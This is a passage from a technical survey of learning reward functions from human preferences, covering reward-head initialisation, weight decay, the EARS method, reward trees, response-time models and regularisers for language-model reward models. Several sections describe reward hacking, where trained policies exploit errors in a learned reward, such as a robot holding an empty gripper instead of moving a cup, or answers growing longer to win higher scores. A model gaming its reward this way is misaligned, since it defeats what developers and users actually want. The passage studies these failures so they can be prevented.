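$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -\sigma(-z)\,(h_A-h_B), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_A} = -\sigma(-z)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_B} = \sigma(-z)\,w.$$

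If the head's weights $w$ start at zero, every response scores 0 and every comparison has a loss of 0.69, so the model starts without the arbitrary preferences that random weights would produce. The first step changes only the head, because the gradient for the layers below it is proportional to $w$. The head moves along the average difference between preferred and rejected hidden states, and the lower layers begin to change at the next step. If the hidden states were also zero, neither the head nor the layers below it would receive a gradient, so the model could not learn.

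A large random head has the opposite effect. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, each typically differing by about 1 between the two responses. If the head's entries have a standard deviation of 1, the starting gap typically has a size of 64, with a random sign. About half the comparisons start on the wrong side, and the average loss is about 25. Each comparison on the wrong side also sends a gradient of length 64 into the hidden states, which can disrupt pretrained features before the head has learned anything. Comparisons that start on the right side contribute almost nothing. Reducing the standard deviation to 1/64 brings the typical gap down to 1.

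If the developer freezes the network below the head, Soudry and colleagues' linear results apply exactly, and so does the flattery problem. With 1,000 comparisons, a head of 4,096 weights keeps its random starting values in at least 3,096 directions unless a penalty or norm bound shrinks them. When the lower layers also train, hidden states can change in those directions, and the starting values left there can affect the fit. Experiments are then needed to measure how much scores differ between random seeds.

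### What weight decay, spectral limits and early stopping bound

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent this is the same as an L2 penalty. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies the shrinkage separately from the gradient step, which limits the size of each weight. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, a weight of size $1/\lambda$ shrinks by $\eta$ at each step, and Adam can only keep pushing it outwards by about the same amount. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW computes each step from all the data and converges, under mild conditions on its settings, the final weights satisfy the optimality conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

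In the two-feature example, AdamW with $\lambda=1$ would therefore converge to the box fit of (1, 0.5), but an L2 penalty with the same coefficient would not. Unlike projection onto a box, AdamW also shrinks the leftover flattery weight, because decay continues without a gradient. At a more typical $\lambda$ of 0.1, each weight could grow to 10, which is a very loose limit for a head with thousands of weights.

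AdamW's weight decay may also take a long time to have any effect. Over a whole run, it multiplies a weight that has no gradient by about $e^{-\lambda S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps and $\lambda=0.1$, $S$ is 0.1 and decay removes only 1% of the weight. A flattery weight of 0.8 would end at 0.79. In a run this short, the starting weights matter far more than the box that AdamW would eventually confine them to.

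Under Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, the same coefficient limits each matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) show in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that decay of $\lambda$ limits this norm to $1/\lambda$. A reward head is a matrix with one row, so its spectral norm is its Euclidean length. If a developer trained the head in the example with Muon and $\lambda=1$, the weights would converge to the L2 fit of (0.96, 0.28), and the greedy policy would choose the thorough answer instead of the short one that AdamW's box favours.

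Spectral limits multiply across layers. In a simple ReLU network without constant terms, if three layers can each lengthen a vector at most tenfold, an input of length 1 can score no more than 1,000, which is a loose limit. A transformer's attention and normalisation layers need separate analysis.

Early stopping limits how far the weights move from their starting values, but not how large those values are. A large random head therefore stays large, and the undetermined flattery weight stays at exactly 0.8. Small movements in individual weights can also add up to a large change in the score. Adam can move each weight by roughly 0.1 over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. If all 4,096 weights in a head moved by 0.1 in the direction that favours one response, and each entry of the two responses' hidden states differed by 1, the gap between their scores would change by about 410.

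## Simulated control tasks with a known true reward

In a simulated control task, an experimenter can write the true reward as a short program, hide it from the learning algorithm and use it to answer the comparisons. The experimenter can then check the learned reward against the true one, which isn't possible with real people because nobody knows their true reward. However, the simulated answers are less realistic, because they follow a formula and usually contain either no errors or exactly the kind of errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

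### Rank agreement, weight recovery and true return

Rank agreement compares how two rewards order a fixed set of trajectories. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rewards put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five trajectories make ten pairs, so agreement on nine gives a tau of 0.8. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Dividing all the weights by 10, or passing each trajectory's total through a tanh, leaves tau unchanged.

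Weight recovery compares the learned weights with the true ones, so it makes sense only when both rewards are linear in the same features. The angle between the two weight vectors, unlike the distance between them, does not depend on their scale.

An experimenter can also train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one. This comes closest to measuring what a developer cares about, but it takes the most computing time, and the result depends partly on how well the policy learns.

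These measures can disagree badly. Suppose five trajectories have true returns of 10, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the learned reward swaps the top two. Tau is 0.8, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring trajectory earns a true return of 2 instead of 10. If the learned reward instead keeps the best trajectory on top and reverses the other four, tau falls to −0.2, but the policy still earns 10.

### Linear rewards over features written by a language model

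In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill use rank agreement to test linear rewards. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), learns the reward without running the simulator.

First, two copies of Google's Gemini 3 choose the features in a scripted conversation, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator. They list things a person might care about, drop those the simulator's observations can't measure, and write a Python function for each of the rest. For lockdown rules in a pandemic, the features might be the fraction of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules, and the hospital capacity. They also guess the smallest and largest total each feature could reach over an episode.

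EARS then learns one weight per feature. It generates imaginary trajectories by drawing each feature's total at random from its guessed range, then collects preferences between pairs of them. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which is meant to make them easier to compare.

For error-free answers, EARS finds the weights with the linear program and the tolerance of 0.0001 described in the previous section. The paper's equation limits the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 bound), but the code restricts each weight to [−1, 1] and rescales the solution afterwards. The rescaling cannot affect the published results, because rank agreement does not depend on scale.

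A box and an L1 ball can lead to different trade-offs between features, and here they also lead to different questions. EARS prioritizes pairs for which the allowed weights give the widest range of score differences. Before any answers arrive, a pair that differs by 3 in each of two features has a range of 12 in the box but only 6 under an L1 bound of 1. A pair that differs by 5 in a single feature has a range of 10 under both. EARS would therefore ask about the first pair with the box and the second with the L1 bound.

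The scale of the features also affects which pairs the method selects. In the glucose task described below, an episode has 5,760 steps, so a feature between 0 and 1 at each step can total 5,760, while a flag for the patient's death is at most 1. Unless the designer rescales the features, a pair that differs only in the death flag has a range of at most 2, while a pair that differs only in the other feature can have a range of up to 11,520. The method would then rarely select pairs that differ only in the death flag, although the true reward penalizes death far more than anything else.

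For noisy answers, EARS uses an ensemble of ten small neural networks to choose its questions, looking for pairs on which their predictions disagree. It then sets the networks aside and fits a single linear model with the logistic loss, without a penalty or a bound. Contradictory answers usually keep the weights of this logistic fit finite, but even one can leave the linear program with no solution.

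Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three existing simulators, with two true rewards for each:

| Task | Steps per episode | Numbers in each observation | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdown rules | 192 | 312 | Critical cases, strictness and changes of rule, with or without a penalty for tightening while infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 5,760 | 96 | Mainly health risk, or mainly cost |
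| Driving automated cars on a highway | 300 | 50 | Speed with safe distances, or speed alone |

They measured tau on 500 trajectories per task, saved while a policy was training on the true reward. In the version closest to practical use, another Gemini model read a description of the goal and answered the comparisons, by majority vote over three attempts. The obvious alternative is to give a language model the same description and ask it to write the reward function directly. With a very detailed description, which a separate model wrote after seeing the true reward's code, the average over three runs was as follows:

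| True reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with the tightening penalty | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without it | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and distance | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A description like one a careful person might write gave similar results on the glucose task, where tau for the health-risk reward rose from 0.27 to 0.85. On the harder traffic reward, tau fell from 0.27 to −0.03. Even with the detailed description, EARS reached only 0.20 on that reward, with a standard error just as large. The features, Gemini's answers or the fit could each be the cause, and this experiment can't separate them.

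### What the designed features contribute

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to generate 2,000 noisy answers instead. This let them test the designed features more directly, by repeating the procedure with the simulator's raw observations in their place.

| True reward | Designed features | Raw observations |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with the tightening penalty | 0.73 | −0.42 |
| Pandemic, without it | 0.94 | −0.05 |
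| Glucose, health risk | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.71 means the two rewards order about 86% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.07 means about 54%, barely better than guessing. Both versions fit a linear reward, so the difference comes from the features and the questions they make possible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that raw observations contain many quantities unrelated to the goal, and that the method wastes questions on them. With 312 observations, there are 48,516 ways to choose two that differ, so 2,000 questions can cover only a small fraction of them.

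The designed features can also capture most of the nonlinearity. The cost version of the glucose reward includes a fixed penalty whenever blood glucose drops below 70. This penalty is a step function of the raw reading, but it is linear in a designed feature that equals 1 below 70 and 0 otherwise.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because of how the experiment produced the answers. Computing the true reward requires a full simulated episode, but an imagined trajectory is only a list of feature totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a substitute reward that takes feature totals as input, and used it to answer the questions. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories on which they later measured tau, so information about the test reached the learner through the answers. The substitute also depends only on the features, whereas a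 real person might prefer one of two trajectories for a reason that no feature records. The experiments in which Gemini answered from a description avoid the leak of test information, though Gemini also saw only the imagined totals.

The experiments also don't show how well a policy trained on the learned rewards would perform. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained none, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. They argue that tau is still a strong measure, since it covers the ranking of all the trajectories, while a policy's return reflects only the ones it follows. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare rewards in general. But for a developer who intends to train a policy, an error near the top of the ranking matters far more than one near the bottom. A policy may also find behaviour unlike any of the 500 trajectories, all of which came from training on the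 true reward.

### Neural baselines that change several things at once

A clean test of linearity would train a linear model and a neural network on the same features and comparisons and evaluate both in the same way. The neural baselines in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' paper do not provide such a test. Both have two hidden layers of 64 units and apply a tanh inside the network but leave the final score unbounded. They learned from comparisons between real trajectories collected while training a policy on the true reward.

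One baseline sums the observations over each trajectory and rescales every total to a common range. The other joins the observations from all the steps into one list without rescaling. In the pandemic task, that list would contain about 60,000 numbers, so the first layer would need nearly four million weights. EARS needed far fewer comparisons than the second baseline to reach the same tau and usually matched or beat the first.

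The three methods differ in their inputs, whether they rescale them, how they choose pairs and whether the reward is linear. The two baselines share an architecture and a training procedure, so the gap between them shows how much the inputs and their scaling alone can matter. EARS's advantage therefore doesn't show that linear rewards learn faster than neural ones. Fitting a small network to EARS's features and answers could settle that question with fairly little work.

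### Reward trees

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, hold more of the set-up constant. They compare neural rewards with decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear reward but still readable. A tree sorts each step into a leaf using yes-or-no tests on its features, such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50, and gives the same reward to every step in that leaf.

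The tree can't learn by gradient descent, because small changes to its questions mostly leave the predictions unchanged and sometimes make them jump. Bewley and colleagues fit it in stages:

1. Estimate one total score for each trajectory from the comparisons, using Bradley–Terry.
2. Give each leaf the average score per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there.
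3. Add the question that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, and repeat.
4. Remove questions that contribute little.

This procedure limits the reward without explicitly bounding any weight. After the first stage, it rescales the scores so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length, and shifts them so that the lowest or highest is zero. Each leaf's reward is an average of per-step scores from the data, so it stays within their range however extreme the policy's behaviour becomes. A linear reward, by contrast, keeps rising as the policy pushes a feature further in the rewarded direction.

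The shift addresses the episode-length problem from the earlier lander example, in which a constant reward per step made hovering worthwhile. In this landing task, a finished episode generally means success, so Bewley and colleagues make all the rewards negative so that each extra step lowers the total reward.

The tests use three simulated flying tasks. In Follow, the aircraft has to turn and fly in formation with another one. In Chase, it has to keep a distance of 20 from an aircraft that turns at random, while staying above an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway. Every reward model received 1,000 error-free comparisons among 200 trajectories and the same 30 features, which the researchers designed with help from aerospace engineers. They repeated each experiment ten times.

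They report the loss in true return as a fraction of the gap between an agent that has the true reward and one that acts at random. Zero is as good as having the true reward, and 1 is no better than random. The medians were:

| Reward model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.014 |
| Tree that reduces ordering errors | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Tree that reduces the variance of scores | 0.284 | 0.126 | 0.062 |

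The negative value means agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may guide the agent more smoothly towards the goal.

The neural network did best on every task, though the better tree came close on two. The tree lagged most on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three of the features. A tree approximates a slope with steps, so an aircraft that moves closer but stays within the same leaf gains no reward. A linear model could have represented this reward exactly, but the study did not include one. On Chase, a linear model would probably have handled the ideal distance of 20 poorly, just as a single weight on length could not favour medium-length answers in the earlier example. The tree's disadvantage shrank as the true reward became less linear, but Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that this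 pattern is only suggestive, since they tested only three tasks.

The experiments also varied the data, with five repeats per setting. Neither kind of model lost much performance when trained on only a quarter of the comparisons, and both tolerated up to about 20% wrong answers. These results give little support to the usual worry that a neural reward model needs far more data than a simpler one, although the 30 features helped the networks a great deal.

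The best tree for Chase shows a different advantage of readable models. It has 17 leaves, so a person can check all of it. It includes the altitude limit of 50, which the agent broke in only 8 of 500 flights. The ideal distance of 20 is missing, since the tree's lowest distance threshold is 43.3. One leaf gives a high reward for being more than 73 away from the other aircraft. The researchers traced this to one step of one flight. That flight was among the ten best overall, so the bad step received a good score too. An engineer could remove that leaf or collect more comparisons around it. A neural reward might contain the same mistake with no obvious way to find it.

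### Large true weights and response times

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) measures how the size of the true weights affects learning, which none of these earlier experiments does. In its simulation, the true reward is linear and the learner knows the features, so the learner only has to estimate the weights.

They drew pairs of options at random from a sphere of radius 1, in 5 and in 10 dimensions, and generated ten datasets for each length of the true weight vector. The error in the weights from the ordinary logistic fit grew rapidly with that length, which agrees with the earlier analysis of decisive choices. But the error is the distance between the estimated and true vectors, not scaled by their length, so part of the growth comes from the vectors being longer. A policy that only ranks options depends on the angle between the vectors,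 which these results don't include.

Sawarni and colleagues reduce this error by adding information, in the form of how long people take to choose. Their model treats a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. If the reward gap is $r$, then

$$P(\text{better option chosen}) = \sigma(2r), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh r}{r},$$

where $T$ is the decision time. As the gap grows from 3 to 4, the probability moves only from 99.75% to 99.97%, but the average time falls by a quarter. Their formulas for large samples make the same point. For a single pair that people judge repeatedly, raising the gap from 1 to 3 multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 43 if one uses choices alone, and by about 2.3 with response times.

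The two formulas together imply that $r = \mathbb{E}[Y]/\mathbb{E}[T]$, where $Y$ is 1 for one choice and −1 for the other. An obvious method is to estimate the average time $t$ for each pair and minimise the squared error $(Y - r\,t)^2$. But if the true gap is 3 and the estimated time is 10% too long, this gives a gap of 2.73. Sawarni and colleagues correct for the error with a rough first estimate of the reward, $\tilde r$, and minimise

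$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2\Big].$$

With a rough estimate of 2.7 and the same error in the time, the answer becomes 2.97. Its error now depends only on the product of the errors in $t$ and $\tilde r$, so the first estimate can be quite poor.

In the linear simulations, the corrected method beat both the logistic fit and the uncorrected method. In separate experiments, Sawarni and colleagues used random three-layer neural networks as the true reward and fitted neural networks to the answers. They measured the error in the fitted reward and the reward lost by using it to choose between the two options in each of 3,000 new pairs. They did the same with 10,000 pairs from a public collection of generated images, with an existing image-scoring model as the true reward, and the corrected method again did best.

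The linear and neural experiments have different true rewards, so we can't use them to decide which form is better, but they do suggest that response times help with both. The simulated times followed exactly the model that the method assumes, so real people's times would be a harder test. Choosing between two given options is also much easier than controlling an aircraft, because the policy can't search for other options where the learned reward is wrong.

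### Accurate rewards that produce poor policies

A policy that can search may exploit errors in the learned reward that don't show up in any comparison. Suppose a robot must move a cup towards a shelf, and the designer supplies two features, how far the cup has moved and how long the gripper has been closed. The two features are equal in every recorded attempt, because the gripper stays closed in proportion to the cup's progress. A linear fit that starts at zero gives them equal weights, say 1 each. It orders every comparison correctly, including the held-out ones, and its tau on the recorded attempts is 1.

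A successful attempt with features (4, 4) scores 8. A policy can also close the gripper on nothing and hold it there, which gives features (0, 10) and a score of 10. The policy learns to do this and never moves the cup. A tighter box or L2 bound would shrink both weights equally, so the empty gripper would still score higher.

This is an example of reward misidentification, in which a learned reward fits the preferences by relying on the wrong features. Tien and colleagues presented early evidence of it at ICLR 2023 from simulated tasks, where learned rewards did well on held-out comparisons but produced poor policies. They describe the cause as causal confusion, meaning that the model rewards things that merely accompany what people want. They also found, as Bewley and colleagues note, that the risk rises with the model's capacity. This is an argument for simple rewards, although the robot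 example shows that even a model with two weights can rely on the wrong features.

Bewley and colleagues' own results include a milder version of this. On Follow and Land, the better trees predicted the direction of the comparisons more accurately than the neural networks did, but agents using the trees earned less true reward. The models had learned from these same comparisons, so this accuracy measures fit, not accuracy on held-out comparisons. The best tree for Chase also relied on features that the true reward doesn't contain. The agent using it still did slightly better than with the true reward, so a wrong feature isn't always harmful.

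How much a policy is trained can change which reward model looks best. Most of the flying experiments used an algorithm that learns how the aircraft moves and plans each action from the current reward, and it needed 200 episodes. On Follow, Bewley and colleagues also tried soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns a policy by trial and error, which needed about 50,000 episodes to do as well. The tree based on variance seemed to be the best of the three reward models in the short runs but was the worst in the long runs. A policy that has barely learned to fly can't exploit a reward's faults much, so testing with too little training may hide them.

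Another test is to give the finished reward to a new agent. In most experiments, the reward model and the policy learn together, and the reported result is that policy's performance. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls this policy the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the examples for comparison, and contrasts it with a relearner that starts from random weights and trains on the finished reward. The relearner can fail even though the sampler behaved well. The sampler learned from a changing reward that was repeatedly corrected in the states it had just visited, whereas the relearner may visit states where the final reward is wrong. If only the sampler succeeds, the procedure has trained one policy without producing a reusable reward function. The planning agents in the flying tasks come somewhat closer to this test than most, because they choose each action using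 the current reward and have no trained policy.

EARS's imagined trajectories offer some protection against the gripper problem. Because the method draws each feature separately, it can generate a trajectory in which the arm closes its gripper for a long time while the cup stays where it is. One answer from a person about that trajectory would be enough to show that progress matters more than closing the gripper. Real recordings might never include such a case until a policy had learned to exploit it. But many imagined trajectories are physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people can judge them sensibly.

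### When a linear reward is enough

The case for a linear reward is strongest when there are few comparisons and the features are good. The robot study by Dennler and colleagues tried the same linear model on many sets of features and shows how much depends on their quality. The study involved real people, so there is no known true reward.

Dennler and colleagues had 25 people design signals for Kuri, a small household robot, by choosing videos for its screen, sounds and head movements from large collections. They trained networks to produce features from the behaviours that people tried out and those they ignored. Another 42 people then each ranked ten sets of five behaviours, which gives 100 pairwise comparisons per person. The researchers fitted a neural reward with two hidden layers of 256 units and judged it by how often it predicted unseen choices. They judged the linear reward by how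 closely its weights pointed towards the features of the person's favourite behaviour, averaged over the 100 comparisons. These two scores can't be compared, so the study doesn't show which form of reward works better.

The linear reward's score varied widely with the features used. For videos, with 128 features, it was 0.275 with the best features learned partly from people's exploration, 0.035 with features from a large pretrained video model, and 0.007 with features from a network trained only to compress and reconstruct the behaviours. For sounds, cutting the number of features from 128 to 8 raised the best score from 0.175 to 0.438. With only 100 comparisons, a linear model seems to need a few features that already reflect what people care about, and a large general-purpose model doesn't automatically provide them.

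Being able to read the weights is an advantage, especially before a policy has exploited them. A developer who saw equal weights for moving the cup and closing the gripper would probably notice the problem, but a neural reward has no such weights to inspect. However, a weight can change sign between fits that agree equally well with the preferences, as the leg contact weight did in the two Lunar Lander runs. A weight that looks wrong may therefore be harmless, and one that looks sensible may have come about by chance.

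The main objection to linear rewards is that they can only be as good as their features, and the evidence so far suggests that features matter more than the choice between a linear model and a network. The neural rewards in the flying tasks worked well with 1,000 comparisons, but they also had 30 carefully chosen features. EARS's linear rewards did badly without carefully chosen features. We can't tell from these results how a network would do with EARS's features, or how a linear model would do with those from the flying tasks.

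A developer can at least look for signs that the features are inadequate. If people answer without errors and the linear program has no solution, no weighted sum of the features can explain the answers. If the answers are noisy, the developer can ask people the same questions twice and compare their consistency with the model's accuracy. If people repeat 95% of their choices but the best linear reward predicts only 70% of them, a feature is probably missing or has the wrong form. Fitting a small network to the same features helps to distinguish the two, because it can correct a feature's form but can't add a missing feature. These checks cover only the kinds of behaviour that people have compared, so the developer still has to watch what a trained policy does.

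## Experiments on language-model reward models

The neural rewards in the flying tasks started from 30 carefully chosen features, whereas a language-model reward model starts from a hidden state with thousands of entries, which reward training usually continues to change. Since the true reward is unknown here, some experimenters use an existing reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model judges the comparisons, the responses that a new reward model picks, or the behaviour of a trained policy.

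### Which part of the score grows

Leaving out the constant, the score is the product of two lengths and an angle:

$$R(x,y) = w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

where $w$ is the reward head, $h$ the hidden state and $\psi$ the angle between them. Larger scores lower the logistic loss on every comparison the model already gets right, so training should increase at least one of the three factors. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, checked this on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The head hardly grew. Its length started near 1 and stayed within about 2% of that. The distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses grew throughout training, and much more for some pairs than for others.

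The short training run explains part of this result. With 51,200 comparisons in batches of 128, one pass takes 400 steps, and the learning rate for the 3-billion-parameter models peaked at 0.000003 before declining. If the optimiser was Adam or a variant of it, each weight in the head could change by only about 0.0006, whereas a typical starting weight in a head of 2,048 entries is 0.022. A norm bound of 2 on the head would therefore never take effect. The scores could still grow, because the layers below the head have billions of weights that can change together.

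Hong and colleagues argue that a widening spread in the lengths of the hidden states causes the reward model to over-optimise, meaning that it improves on familiar data but stalls or gets worse on new data. However, the lengths they plot vary little, from about 91 to 93 for one Llama model and from about 174 to 186 for one Qwen model, as expected given that both families normalise the final hidden state. A 2% difference in length changes a score by 2%, so most of the difference between two scores must come from the angle between the hidden state and the weight vector. The spread in lengths may be a result of growing scores rather than the cause of over-optimisation.

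### Pulling the average score to zero

Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big[R(\text{preferred}_i)+R(\text{rejected}_i)\big]\right)^2,$$

where $|B|$ is the number of comparisons in the batch. The expression in large brackets is the batch's average score.

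As printed, this formula doesn't limit extreme scores. In a batch of two comparisons where both preferred answers score 10 and both rejected answers score −10, the average is zero, so there is no penalty. If the preferred answers score 1.5 and the rejected answers 0.5, the penalty is 1 before multiplying by $\lambda$. The formula mainly fixes the additive constant that comparisons don't determine. But the gradient that Hong and colleagues print belongs to a different penalty, half the sum of the squared scores divided by $|B|$. That penalty would be 100 for the first batch and 1.25 for the second, and it would shrink every score, as their explanation describes. The paper therefore doesn't make clear whether the experiments constrained the average score or the size of all the scores.

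For the first tests, a gold model called ArmoRM labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from 17 language models. The new data combined unseen prompts with answers from four language models that were not used to produce the training data.

| Base model | Familiar data, accuracy: plain | With BSR | New data, Kendall's tau: plain | With BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0.507 | 0.521 |
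| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84.8% | 84.9% | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0% | 85.4% | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The penalty helped the two larger models most on new data, but the gain was small compared with the loss from unfamiliar answers, which a trained policy also produces. Without the penalty, the larger Qwen model's tau was 0.705 on new prompts with answers from familiar models, and 0.587 when the answers came from new models too.

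Hong and colleagues also tried a harder limit, dividing the score gap by $\sqrt{R(\text{preferred})^2+R(\text{rejected})^2}$. The result can't exceed $\sqrt 2$, so the model can't predict a preference with more than about 80% probability. This version did worse than plain Bradley–Terry in all 16 tests. A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a set margin, gave mixed results. A loss that pushes every preferred answer above zero and every rejected one below zero did worse throughout. Hong and colleagues take this last result as support for their hypothesis, because the extra push should enlarge the hidden states further. Another explanation is that this loss forces all prompts to share one dividing line, although a rejected answer to an easy prompt may be better than a preferred answer to a hard one.

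### What happened after policy training

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against the larger Qwen reward models using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the other samples for that prompt. With the plain reward model, the gold score stopped improving in the second half of training, although the learned reward kept rising. With BSR, the gold score continued to rise. This is direct evidence about reward over-optimisation, but it comes from only one policy and one pair of reward models.

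A larger test evaluated 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers. The worse answer is longer and better formatted in the hard pairs, while style favours the better answer in the easy pairs.

| $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
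| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper claims a gain of more than 5% on complex tasks. On the hard pairs, accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points (9% relative) at $\lambda=0.001$ and 7.9 points (17%) at $\lambda=0.01$. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell by about as much, so overall accuracy stayed flat. A reward model that had only started giving less credit for length and good formatting would produce this pattern. The plain model was a checkpoint released by the developer Skywork, not a matched training run. However, the model with the weakest penalty scored almost the same as the checkpoint, so the penalty probably explains most of the change.

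The results from the trained policies are consistent with this interpretation. Hong and colleagues used the reward model with $\lambda=0.001$ to train another small Qwen policy. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares answers with a reference and a correction removes some of its preference for length. The clearer result was the reduction in average answer length, which was 2,247 before reward training, 2,180 with the plain reward model and 1,337 with BSR. The reported 40% reduction is relative to the policy before reward training. The win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, a gain of 0.61 points, which is reported as a relative gain of 7%.

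### Pairs that lie close together

Widely separated hidden states also affect how strongly each comparison influences training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, start from the reward head's gradient, $-\sigma(-z)\,(h_A-h_B)$, the formula from the section on starting values, where A is the preferred response, B the rejected one and $z$ the score gap. Its length is

$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = \sigma(-z)\,\|h_A-h_B\|.$$

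The first factor is the prediction error and the second is the distance between the two representations. Suppose the model gives even odds within each of two pairs, so the error is 0.5 for both. If the representations lie 10 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other, the gradients have lengths 5 and 0.5. The distant pair therefore has ten times the effect on the weight update, although the errors are equal.

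For the layers below the head, the result is only an upper bound:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\| \le \sigma(-z)\,k\,\|h_A-h_B\|, \qquad k=\sqrt{1+(L_g\|w\|)^2}.$$

Here $\theta$ covers all the weights. The bound assumes that if two responses have similar hidden states, a change in the network's weights moves those hidden states in similar ways, and $L_g$ measures how closely this holds. This isn't guaranteed in a large network, so Xie and colleagues checked it by comparing the distance with the full gradient of the score gap. The correlation was 0.93 for a Gemma model, and for a Llama model it rose from 0.68 at the start to 0.93 after some training.

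Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by

$$\frac{\mu_t}{\|h_A-h_B\|+\epsilon}, \qquad \mu_{t+1}=0.9\,\mu_t+0.1\times(\text{average distance in the batch}).$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\mu_t$ is 4, the two pairs above receive weights of 0.4 and 4, and both gradients at the head have length 2. The algorithm treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients, so training can't lower the loss merely by moving the hidden states apart.

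RewardBench, a collection of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning, gave these accuracies:

| Base model and training data | Reasoning: plain | NormBT | Average: plain | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

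The gains in reasoning average 5.3 percentage points. The theory predicts these gains because the reasoning category contains many pairs of near-identical programs, one of which has a small bug. In a repeat with five random seeds and half the data, the gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points in reasoning and 1.5 ± 0.6 points overall.

One statistical argument against the correction is that, in a linear model with fixed features, a comparison with a large feature difference should affect the weights more, because it carries more information about them. Reweighting a comparison has the same effect as changing how often it appears in the data, so NormBT can also change the final trade-off between features. If close pairs are near-duplicates with arbitrary labels, NormBT will amplify the noise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that their datasets exclude pairs with identical ratings.

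Normalising the hidden state itself was less useful. Adding a normalisation layer before the head left average accuracy at 72.3% and lowered reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 73.2%. Such a layer makes hidden states similar in length but doesn't make all pairs equally far apart. The table's row for this layer is identical to the row for one gradient-clipping setting, so one of the two may be a copying error.

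The NormBT experiments tested the reward models by best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the response it scores highest from up to 402 for a prompt, and a gold model scores the choice. NormBT's choices scored higher than those of the alternatives. The experiments did not include training a policy, which could search beyond a fixed set of samples. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum to train the reward models, so the gain might differ under the Adam variants that most developers use.

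### Heads with non-negative weights

A constraint on the sign of the weights is another way to restrict the head. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the hidden state with a list of non-negative factors $\theta$ and score a response by

$$R(x,y)=\theta(x,y)\cdot\Phi, \qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\quad \Phi_k\ge 0.$$

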